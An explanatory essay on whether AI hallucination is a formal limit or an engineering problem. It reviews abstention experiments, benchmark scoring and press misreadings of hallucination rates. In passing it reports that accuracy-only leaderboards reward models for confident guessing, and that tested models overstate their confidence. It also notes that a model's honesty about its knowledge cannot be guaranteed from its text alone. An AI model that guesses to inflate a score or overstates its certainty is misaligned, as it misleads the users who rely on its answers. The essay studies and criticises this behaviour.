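On July 15, 2026, the Russian technology site SecurityLab reported that scientists had found proof that AI will never solve some tasks, however much data it gets (Antipov, 2026). The article, *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?* ("Does AI really have no limits?"), links to its source, *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, a paper in *Nature Communications* by Matthew Colbrook, Igor Mezić and Alexei Stepanenko. The paper is about predicting changing systems such as ocean currents, not about chatbots.

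The researchers study Koopman learning, a method of choosing measurements that make complicated change easier to analyze. Suppose a quantity squares itself at every step, going from 3 to 9 to 81 to 6,561. Its growth is nonlinear, but its logarithm doubles each time. The method searches for measurements that behave this simply and extracts the system's characteristic frequencies and growth rates. In an earlier paper, *Limits and Powers of Koopman Learning* (2024), the same three researchers asked when this can be done reliably.

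They construct adversarial systems that mislead learning algorithms in two main ways. The systems can prevent an algorithm from telling when it has seen enough data, much as no finite number of addresses can prove that house 13 is missing. They can also hide the important pattern or make it nearly indistinguishable from another. In the worst cases, an algorithm can do no better than a coin toss, even with infinite data.

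Antipov explains these causes accurately but is inconsistent about the result's scope. He first writes that no algorithm can reliably work out some systems, then that such a task is unsolvable "within the chosen method", which would leave other methods open. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko's summary of a talk on the subject, *Navigating Limits in Learning Complex Systems*, supports the first claim, stating that certain adversarial systems "inherently resist algorithmic learning with high probability". The headline is broader still, because "tasks" could mean anything people ask of AI.

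The news site was more careful about hallucination than the researchers' own institution, the University of Cambridge. In a press release, the university suggests that the instability that prevents long-range prediction "may also explain why AI chatbots confidently fabricate facts", since a small change in a question can lead to a very different answer that drifts from the facts as it gets longer. Antipov repeats the suggestion but calls it an analogy. He adds that the work doesn't prove chatbots hallucinate for this reason, because language models work differently and their errors depend on data, training and how they generate text.

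His caution is justified. Drift might contribute to errors late in a long answer, but it doesn't explain an invented birthday, which is wrong within the first few words.

The press release also describes a more useful result that the headline omits, an algorithm with built-in error bounds that show when its predictions are trustworthy. The team tested the algorithm on more than 40 years of Arctic sea ice data, and it outperformed leading AI models while running on a standard laptop.

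## 2026: how far answering "I don't know" reduces hallucination

OpenAI said in a September 2025 post that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain from answering. In the same post, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA. One abstained on about half the questions and the other on almost none. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

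| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini first, although gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, made far fewer errors.

More than half of the answers the newer model gave were wrong, so abstaining did not make it reliable. If each right answer added a point and each wrong answer deducted one, it would score −4 and o4-mini −51, both below the 0 that a program would get by always replying "I don't know".

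These totals can't show whether the newer model declined the right questions, because the two models may also differ in what they know. Kalai and colleagues provided better evidence in the version of their paper that *Nature* published in April 2026. They gave the newer model, which they now call GPT-5-mini, the SimpleQA questions with and without an instruction to make its best guess. Without the instruction, it declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. With the instruction, it declined 1.5% and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong.

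When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per 100, which produced roughly six more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. It had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Under the same instruction, o4-mini got 20.2% right, slightly less than GPT-5-mini, so its earlier lead in plain accuracy had come from guessing more rather than knowing more.

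### Stating the penalty in the question

In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as an unintended result of how developers train and evaluate models "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". They also state the limits of their theorem more clearly than before. After explaining why a model may invent a birthday missing from its data, they add, "This is only expected from pretraining, before further alignment steps". The abstract still mentions "unavoidable errors" when discussing pretraining, and a hurried reader could think the phrase applies to chatbots. Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI, which benefits if people think the problem is fixable.

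Assistants were still poor at saying "I don't know" when the researchers tried them in November 2025. The researchers asked three of them what PGGB stands for, initials used by the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them said it didn't know or asked for context.

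Kalai and colleagues now call a question that states its own scoring an open rubric. With a closed rubric, which is more usual, the model isn't told the scoring. In 2025 the researchers proposed a penalty for wrong answers, but in their new experiment they mostly used a reward for abstaining, because they find it easier to understand. At a confidence threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives the penalty version's scores of 1, 0 and −3, so both versions reward the same behavior.

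No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, because a made-up weight limit for an elevator does more harm than a made-up acronym. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Anthropic has used a "net score" that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than ignoring wrong answers, but too lenient or too strict for many uses. A model that is given the penalty for each question can guess when the penalty is low, as in a quiz, and decline to answer when it is high, as with the elevator's weight limit.

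### The experiment with four models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to see how scoring affects the case for one remedy, a consistency check. The model answers each question twice, and the system withholds the answer if the two disagree. The table gives points per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

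| Model | Accuracy, closed rubric | Net score, closed rubric | Accuracy, open rubric | Net score, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The number of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score. With a closed rubric, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 per 100 questions to 14, but GPT-5 also gave seven fewer right answers. Grok 4's wrong answers fell from 47 to 15, and its right answers fell by 13. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28 to 9, and its right answers fell by ten. Claude Opus 4.5, which had already been declining about a third of the questions, had the smallest drop in wrong answers, from 30 to 20, and gave three fewer right answers.

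The check is crude and misses any mistake that a model makes twice, but it removed between a third and two thirds of the errors without any new training. It also lowered every model's plain accuracy, which gives a developer who wants to top an accuracy leaderboard a reason not to use it.

With an open rubric, every score in the table rose. The accuracy gain of one or two points came from having the model pick the better of its two answers, a check the researchers used in place of abstention when wrong answers carried no penalty. Abstention can't explain the gain, because withholding answers can't raise the number of right ones.

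The table also suggests that, for adopting this remedy, having a penalty matters more than stating it. The check raised the net score under both rubrics, and for three of the models the gain was larger when the rubric was closed. Stating the penalty also led the models to adjust their behavior without any check. Mentioning the scoring in the question alone raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. An open rubric can also tell a cautious model when to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 got nine more questions right per 100 when the instructions told it to guess, so its plain accuracy had understated what it knew.

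The results were worse when wrong answers carried higher penalties. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three in four of a model's answers were right, although its instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models therefore badly overestimated how often they were right.

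Kalai and colleagues ran the four models on default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the table does not rank them fairly. They also note that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that a score based on right, wrong and declined answers ignores hedged ones such as "I would guess". The experiment shows which scoring rules make a remedy look good, but it doesn't test whether developers would respond by training different models.

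### Xing's objection about users and cost

Developers may not want chatbots to say "I don't know", even if they can make them do it. Xing argued in September 2025 that users would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it gave that answer to even 30% of their queries, and that estimating confidence would make a consumer product too expensive.

The 30% is an assumption. Xing calls it a conservative estimate based on OpenAI's paper, but Kalai and colleagues don't estimate how often ChatGPT would need to decline. The closest figure in the paper is the 20% in their example about birthdays, which concerns a single kind of fact and a base model. Abstention rates on SimpleQA don't provide an estimate either, because its questions, such as one about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president, are much more obscure than most of what people ask. Someone who wants help with a cover letter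 would seldom be refused because the model didn't know a fact.

Xing's evidence that users would leave is one experience from an air-quality monitoring project he is involved with in Salt Lake City. People there engage less with the display when it flags uncertain measurements, even though some of the confident readings later prove inaccurate. He gives no numbers, and people may want different things from a pollution display and a chatbot. The effect is plausible, but the anecdote doesn't show how large it would be for ChatGPT. Velldal replied to Science Norway that people don't want clear answers if they are wrong, which is also an opinion.

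How useful "I don't know" is depends on the answer it replaces. With GPT-5-mini, that answer would usually have been wrong. The consistency check is less precise. Per 100 questions, it withheld 29 of Gemini 3 Pro's answers, about ten of which were right, and users could reasonably be annoyed at losing those.

Xing's argument about cost is stronger. He points out that a system has to evaluate several possible responses to estimate its confidence, and that this will remain more expensive than guessing however cheap computers become. The consistency check fits his description, since it requires two answers and a comparison. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their experiment, or about three cents per question for each model and rubric, including the grading. At that price, a million questions would cost about $32,000. Three cents is negligible for a law firm checking a citation, but it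 adds up for a company whose free chatbot gets millions of queries a day.

However, a model doesn't need several attempts to decline a question. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions without the consistency check. Song and colleagues got small models to decline unanswerable problems by changing a tenth of the training problems, and a developer does this training once, not with every query. OpenAI also claims that calibration needs less computation than accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure the difference for a commercial chatbot.

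Xing expects companies to pay for caution in finance, medicine and supply chains, where errors are expensive. So his objection applies mainly to consumer products, and depends on what their makers think users will tolerate.

### What an 86% hallucination rate means

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower the score. At launch, the leading models scored only slightly above zero.

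The company also publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, which is easy to misread. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or a refusal, on the questions it did not get right.

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% on a test where it also had the highest accuracy, which Artificial Analysis put at 57%. The hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the remaining 6%. Excluding partial answers, about 39% of its answers were false, less than half the 86% rate.

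Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divides 86 by 57 and reports that the model gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The division is meaningless because the two percentages have different denominators. The actual figure is 37 divided by 57, or about 0.65. Elsewhere, the article comes closer to the definition by saying that the model is wrong nearly nine times in ten when it goes beyond its training data. Near the end, Live in the Future admits that it couldn't verify how Artificial Analysis defines hallucination.

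The same article presents the *Nature* paper as explaining why this result was "structurally inevitable". But Kalai and colleagues had argued that accuracy tests reward guessing, and people can change those tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done better with nearly the same accuracy. Artificial Analysis listed its accuracy as 55%, and Live in the Future gives its hallucination rate as 50%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5.

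Readers argued about the measure in June 2026, in a Hacker News thread started by oshrimpton (2026). A user called aesthesia explained it with two imaginary models:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 29% |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 60 | 25% | 50% |

Both models give 20 wrong answers, but Model B has the lower hallucination rate because it answers fewer questions correctly and declines more. Another user, grayhatter, thought a rate of 25% was misleading for Model B when half of its answers are false, and wanted to use the share of answers that are false, shown in the last column. Model A is better by that measure. The hallucination rate is useful for judging whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly, but someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the share of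 answers that are false.

A third user, in-silico, suggested that the rate may be unfair to strong models. A model that gets all but the hardest questions right is rated only on those, where it may be least able to detect a mistake.

One commenter, solid_fuel, understood that the rate applies only to questions a model can't answer, but wrote that hallucinations were already known to be "likely to be unfixable" and was surprised that the rates were so high. The rates quoted in the comment range from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. They are weak evidence for that view, because such a wide range suggests that much depends on how developers train their models.

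### Measurements from late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the test. It removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, which lowered most models' scores. The best models still score far above the leaders of a year earlier. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

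The unpublished figures in the table are calculated from published accuracies, net scores and hallucination rates. The figures are rounded, and "declined" includes partial answers. The first two models took the older, easier version of the test, so their results are only roughly comparable with those of the last two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers |
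|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered correctly about as often as GPT-5.5 had on the easier questions, but gave roughly an eighth as many wrong answers, mostly because it abstained more often. It declined to answer more than a third of the questions, though these are hard by design and a chatbot in ordinary use can often look things up.

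Which of the two newest models is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 and the other scores 59. With a penalty of 1, the scores are 46 and 54, and with a penalty of 3, they are about 2 and 45. A student brainstorming for a quiz and a pharmacist checking a dose could sensibly choose different models, or want the same model to behave differently.

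Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. When it fails to give the right answer, it nearly always declines or gives a partial answer. Whatever its accuracy, it gives wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, misreads a similar figure as a share of all questions. Voss reports that Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but Artificial Analysis lists that model at 11% on its high setting and Argon at 4%, so Voss may have mixed up the two. Whichever model it belongs to, the 4.2% is a share of only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Voss says the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, which leaves at most 55%, so it gave wrong answers to no more than about 2.3% of all questions. Voss also treats Grok 4.2's 22% hallucination rate as a share of all questions.

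Voss also calls the 4.2% an "error floor", but it is only the lowest rate measured so far, and future models may go below it. Voss writes that a model doesn't stop when it meets a question it can't answer. But if the 4.2% is right, the model did stop, or gave only a partial answer, on about 96% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

### Leaderboards begin to count abstention

At least one widely used leaderboard has begun to reward abstention, as Kalai and colleagues had urged. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucination on the same test makes up 5%.

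Even a small weight can discourage some guesses. Suppose the second component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, and a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and declines the rest. One more guess raises the index by 0.1 points if it is right. If it is wrong, the hallucination rate goes from zero to one in 50, or 2%, which lowers the index by 0.1 points. Guessing therefore raises the expected index only if the guess is more likely right than wrong, whereas under binary grading any chance of being right would raise the expected score.

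In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed the scoring of its Decision Index, which covers models that choose between given options. A right answer now earns between 50 and 100 points and a wrong one between 0 and 50, depending on the model's confidence, so a confident mistake scores lower than a hesitant one. The index includes a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues had criticized. It now offers models an option to decline, worded in ten different ways.

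## How to tell a formal limit from an engineering problem

A claim that hallucination is unavoidable may rest on a proof that covers the system in question, or it may only describe how developers build and test models today. The difference matters because people can change only the second kind of limit, for example by changing how a leaderboard scores answers. Six questions help to tell the two apart, and they work best in order because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

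1. Which definition of hallucination does the claim use? A proof about one kind of error may establish nothing about another. In a survey of AI risks that governments initiated, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count outdated information about events as hallucination, while Bang and colleagues treat an answer that matches old training data as merely out of date.

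2. Is it an existence claim or a rate claim? An existence claim is compatible with one error in a billion answers, so it gives no guidance on how far to trust a chatbot. In the slides of a talk, Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are statistically negligible*, argues that whether errors are negligible matters more in practice than whether they are inevitable.

3. Does it cover base models, assistants or whole systems? A theorem about base models may not hold after post-training, and a theorem about a model on its own may not hold for a product that can search the web, run code and check its output.

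4. What does it assume about the data and the questions? A proof can be correct and still have little to do with the questions people ask. Bowen Xu, for example, accepts that the 2024 diagonal proof is valid in its own framework but finds its assumptions "too restrictive" to describe hallucination in practice.

5. Does abstention count as an error? If it doesn't, a system can escape the theorem by declining to answer, and what matters is how many questions it can still answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, calls this the system's coverage.

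6. Which assumption could a developer change, and at what price? If someone can afford to change one, the theorem describes an engineering choice. If nobody can, the limit is a practical one as well as a formal one.

The table applies these questions to the main theorems.

| Theorem | What counts as hallucination | Existence or rate | What it covers | Data and questions | Is abstention an error? | Possible change and its price |
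|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | False statement of fact | Rate | Calibrated models writing without a prompt | True corpus, facts without a pattern, few truths among many falsehoods | No, but it reduces calibration | Give up calibration; the text matches natural language less well |
| Xu and colleagues | Mismatch with a reference function | Existence | Computable models without outside knowledge | All possible inputs, with answers chosen to defeat the model | Yes, read literally | Limit the tasks or add outside knowledge; the product is narrower or needs upkeep |
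| Kalavasis and colleagues | Invalid string | Existence | Many generators, including next-token predictors | Correct examples only, and the output must cover the whole language | No, but it reduces breadth | Add examples of errors; people must label them |
| Karpowicz | More confidence than the model's parts supplied | Existence | Models whose parts compete over a fact | Parts with different knowledge | No | Let confidence exceed what the parts supplied; answers can still be truthful |
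| Sikka and Sikka | Wrong answer, or one that is right by accident | Existence | Transformers with limited computation per token | Tasks that need more steps than the model performs | Not considered | Allow longer answers or running code; computing costs rise |
| Kalai and colleagues | Plausible falsehood | Rate | All language models, but mainly important for base models | True corpus, and answers the model can't tell from errors | No | Let the model abstain; it answers fewer questions |
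| Imamura | Wrong "yes" or "no" | Existence | Programs that always finish | Questions in a rich formal language | No | Leave questions unanswered or use a simpler language; coverage shrinks |
| Das and Srivastava | Statement absent from the source of the corpus | Both | Models that produce statements from outside their corpus | Few truths, and no hint about which unseen statements are true | Not treated separately | Give feedback on outputs; someone must check them |

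None of these theorems establishes a minimum error rate above zero for all systems that are allowed to decline to answer. Journalists would need such a theorem to support a headline that AI will always get a certain share of answers wrong.

Claims often become broader at the third question, when someone applies a result about models to whole systems. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) includes Xu and colleagues' corollary that no computable model can prevent *itself* from hallucinating. The corollary leaves open whether a database or a human checker could prevent it. But the survey suggests that if the proof holds, developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination instead of eliminating it. That is sensible advice for a general chatbot, but the corollary doesn't justify it for a system that answers a fixed list of questions.

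Some claims of inevitability don't rest on a theorem. The IIT Library guide quotes Hicks, Humphries and Slater's view that language models "are not designed to represent the world at all". Like Emily Bender's argument in 2023, theirs is about what the models are designed to do. It gives a reason to expect errors but doesn't establish a minimum level of error. Developers can also add components designed for other purposes.

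### What it costs to drop an assumption

Some of the trade-offs in the table are worse than they look. A developer who trains a model to abstain may lose users. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) in which many users preferred falsehoods, either confident or unmarked, to an explicit admission of ignorance. These experiments support Xing's forecast about ChatGPT better than his anecdote about air-quality displays does. Still, people may choose differently once a chatbot's false answer has harmed them.

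Feedback removes the assumption that a model learns only from correct examples. Kalai and colleagues mention a 2018 algorithm by Hanneke and colleagues that reduces hallucination by asking a judge, such as a person, whether particular outputs are valid. The algorithm needs only a reasonable amount of data, but it isn't computationally efficient.

Teaching a model the missing facts can also make it hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) on new information can lower the hallucination rate at first and then raise it.

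A developer can also change what a supervisor can observe. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) presents a proof that supervisors with limited resources who see only a model's text can't guarantee that the model is honest about what it knows. The paper proposes building systems that also report the state of their knowledge in a structured form. It also cites Cynthia Rudin's argument that for high-stakes decisions, people can often replace an opaque model with an equally accurate one whose workings they can inspect. Nobody has yet built an inspectable model that matches a leading chatbot, so for now this remedy is available only for narrower tasks.

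### Vempala's "inevitable"

In November 2026, Georgia Tech quoted Santosh Vempala as saying, "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset." Yet in September 2025, he and three other researchers wrote that hallucinations are inevitable *only for base models*.

Vempala evidently means hallucination in the everyday sense. His next sentence is an existence claim that until a model has seen all the information in the world, there is "a chance it will have to guess", which "could lead to hallucinations". He gives calibration and limited data as conditions but doesn't specify base models, and the words "have to" exclude the possibility that the model abstains.

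His two statements are consistent if "LLMs" means models as they come out of pretraining, calibrated to a corpus that lacks many facts and not yet trained to abstain. Georgia Tech's article supports this reading, because soon after the quotation it turns to post-training and describes open rubrics as a way to reduce hallucination at that stage. In his December 2025 talk on the work with Kalai and colleagues, Vempala also said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. If he now meant assistants such as ChatGPT, he would contradict both the paper and the talk.

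Vempala names calibration as the cause, which does not fit another possible reading of the sentence, as a forecast that companies will keep selling models that guess. They may do so, but the cause would be incentives. Elsewhere in the article he separates the two, saying researchers need to determine how much of the problem is unavoidable and how much comes from "what we're focusing on and not prioritizing".

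Even on the consistent reading, his explanation is looser than the theorem. A model doesn't need to see every possible sum to add correctly, and one that has seen a word thousands of times may still miscount its letters. Georgia Tech's own summary of the 2024 result is that hallucinations are "statistically unavoidable in trained AI models for certain types of data". This keeps the restriction to certain facts but omits the calibration condition. Writing "base LLMs" instead of "LLMs" would have prevented most of the confusion.

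### The unnamed "2025 mathematical proof"

On September 10, 2026, Voss reported on the trade site Auton AI News that a "2025 mathematical proof" had ruled out eliminating hallucinations "under current LLM architectures". The article doesn't name the proof. Neither does the technology vendor ViviScape, which makes the claim in nearly the same words, so one may have copied the other or both may have used the same source.

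The only clue Voss gives to the finding's source is that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it. The report's references include OpenAI's September 2025 paper, so that paper is the best candidate. The phrase "current LLM architectures" would fit Sikka and Sikka better, because their bound comes from the transformer's design. But they write about tasks that need too much computation, whereas Voss writes about gaps in the training data.

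If Voss does mean OpenAI's paper, it doesn't support Voss's claim that no prompt, guardrail or fine-tuning can bring the hallucination rate to zero. A guardrail that replaces every answer with "I don't know" would bring it to zero, and the database and calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe never hallucinate either. Voss overlooks abstention, claiming that a model fills any gap in its knowledge because "completion is all it does".

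Voss also concludes that companies will always have to pay for checking AI output, at roughly $14,200 per employee a year. The claim that some errors will always exist can't support this, because the value of checking depends on the error rate. Suppose checking an answer costs $2 and catches every error, and each uncaught error costs $100. Checking every answer then saves money only if more than 2% of the answers are false. The error rate could fall below 2% without ever reaching zero.

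The case for checking is stronger when it rests on current evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that no combination of methods ensures the reliability that critical fields require, and that better training and tools usually reduce failures without eliminating them. That finding covers the systems of early 2026 and doesn't show that checking will always be necessary. They also write that hallucinations have generally become less likely since January 2025, which Voss doesn't mention. The announcement of their report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, describes hallucinations as "less common".

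### Calling hallucination a mere bug

Optimists can make the opposite mistake and treat hallucination as an ordinary software fault. Mustafa Suleyman predicted in 2023 that it would be largely eliminated by 2025, and Geeky Gadgets reported that OpenAI claimed to have "cracked the code". Fixing a bug usually makes a program do what its programmers intended all along. Some hallucinations can be fixed this way. For example, a model that spells out a word before counting its letters can give the right number.

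But no repair will enable a model to supply a stranger's unpublished birthday or next year's lottery numbers. For these questions, a repair can only stop the model from giving wrong answers. Anyone who promises to fix hallucination should therefore specify whether the model will give right answers or only stop giving wrong ones.

Even a system that is allowed to say "I don't know" can't always answer every question that has an answer. Imamura demonstrates this using a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The axioms prove some statements, refute others and leave the rest open. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every statement they prove and "no" to every statement they refute, even if it can answer "I don't know" or anything else to the open ones.

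A program can go through all possible proofs one by one until it proves or refutes a statement. The search eventually succeeds if the axioms settle the statement, but otherwise it never ends, so it is difficult to know when to give up. Programmers can set a time limit, after which the program answers "I don't know". It then makes no false statements, but it sometimes gives up on a question that a longer search would have settled.

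Imamura doesn't present this result as new mathematics, since it follows from results that logicians had proved by the 1950s. It is a worst-case result and doesn't predict how often a chatbot will err. It does show that letting the model abstain is an incomplete solution, because even a perfectly honest system may have to leave answerable questions unanswered.

### Impossible in general, routine in practice

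No program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every piece of software whether it will ever stop. Yet a checker that may abstain is easy to design. It could follow these rules for programs that take no input and use no randomness:

- If the program has no loops and never calls itself, answer "yes".
- If it finishes within a million steps, answer "yes".
- If it returns to exactly the same state as before, answer "no", because it will repeat itself forever.
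- Otherwise, answer "I don't know".

This checker is never wrong. Programmers can keep adding rules so that it answers more questions, although they will never cover every program.

Program verification, which means proving that software does what its programmers intend, works in a similar way. The proof language Lean ordinarily requires a proof that a function that calls itself will finish. If Lean can't find the proof automatically, the programmer has to supply one or rewrite the function. People can therefore write software and prove that it stops, even though the halting problem is unsolvable.

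Another way around an impossibility theorem is to ask simpler questions. Imamura points out that if statements about whole numbers may use addition but not multiplication, a program can in principle decide every one of them. Alfred Tarski found a method that does the same for a large class of statements about real numbers, even with multiplication. Imamura adds that such a method does not show whether a particular chatbot will answer correctly. A developer would have to connect the chatbot to a program that uses the method.

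Networks of computers provide a precedent from outside logic. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic method can guarantee that a group of computers will reach agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash. Engineers still build databases that run on many machines. They commonly ensure that the machines never settle on conflicting values, and accept that the group may stall when messages are late. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* makes a similar point, that impossibility results in this field "clarified the design space" rather than ending research.

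In these examples, engineers accept sometimes getting no answer so that the answers they do get are right. This is harder with a language model because it has to estimate whether its answer is right. The halting checker abstains when none of its rules applies, which it can determine exactly. The four leading models in the 2026 *Nature* experiment badly overestimated how often they were right, so allowing them to abstain was not enough to make them reliable.
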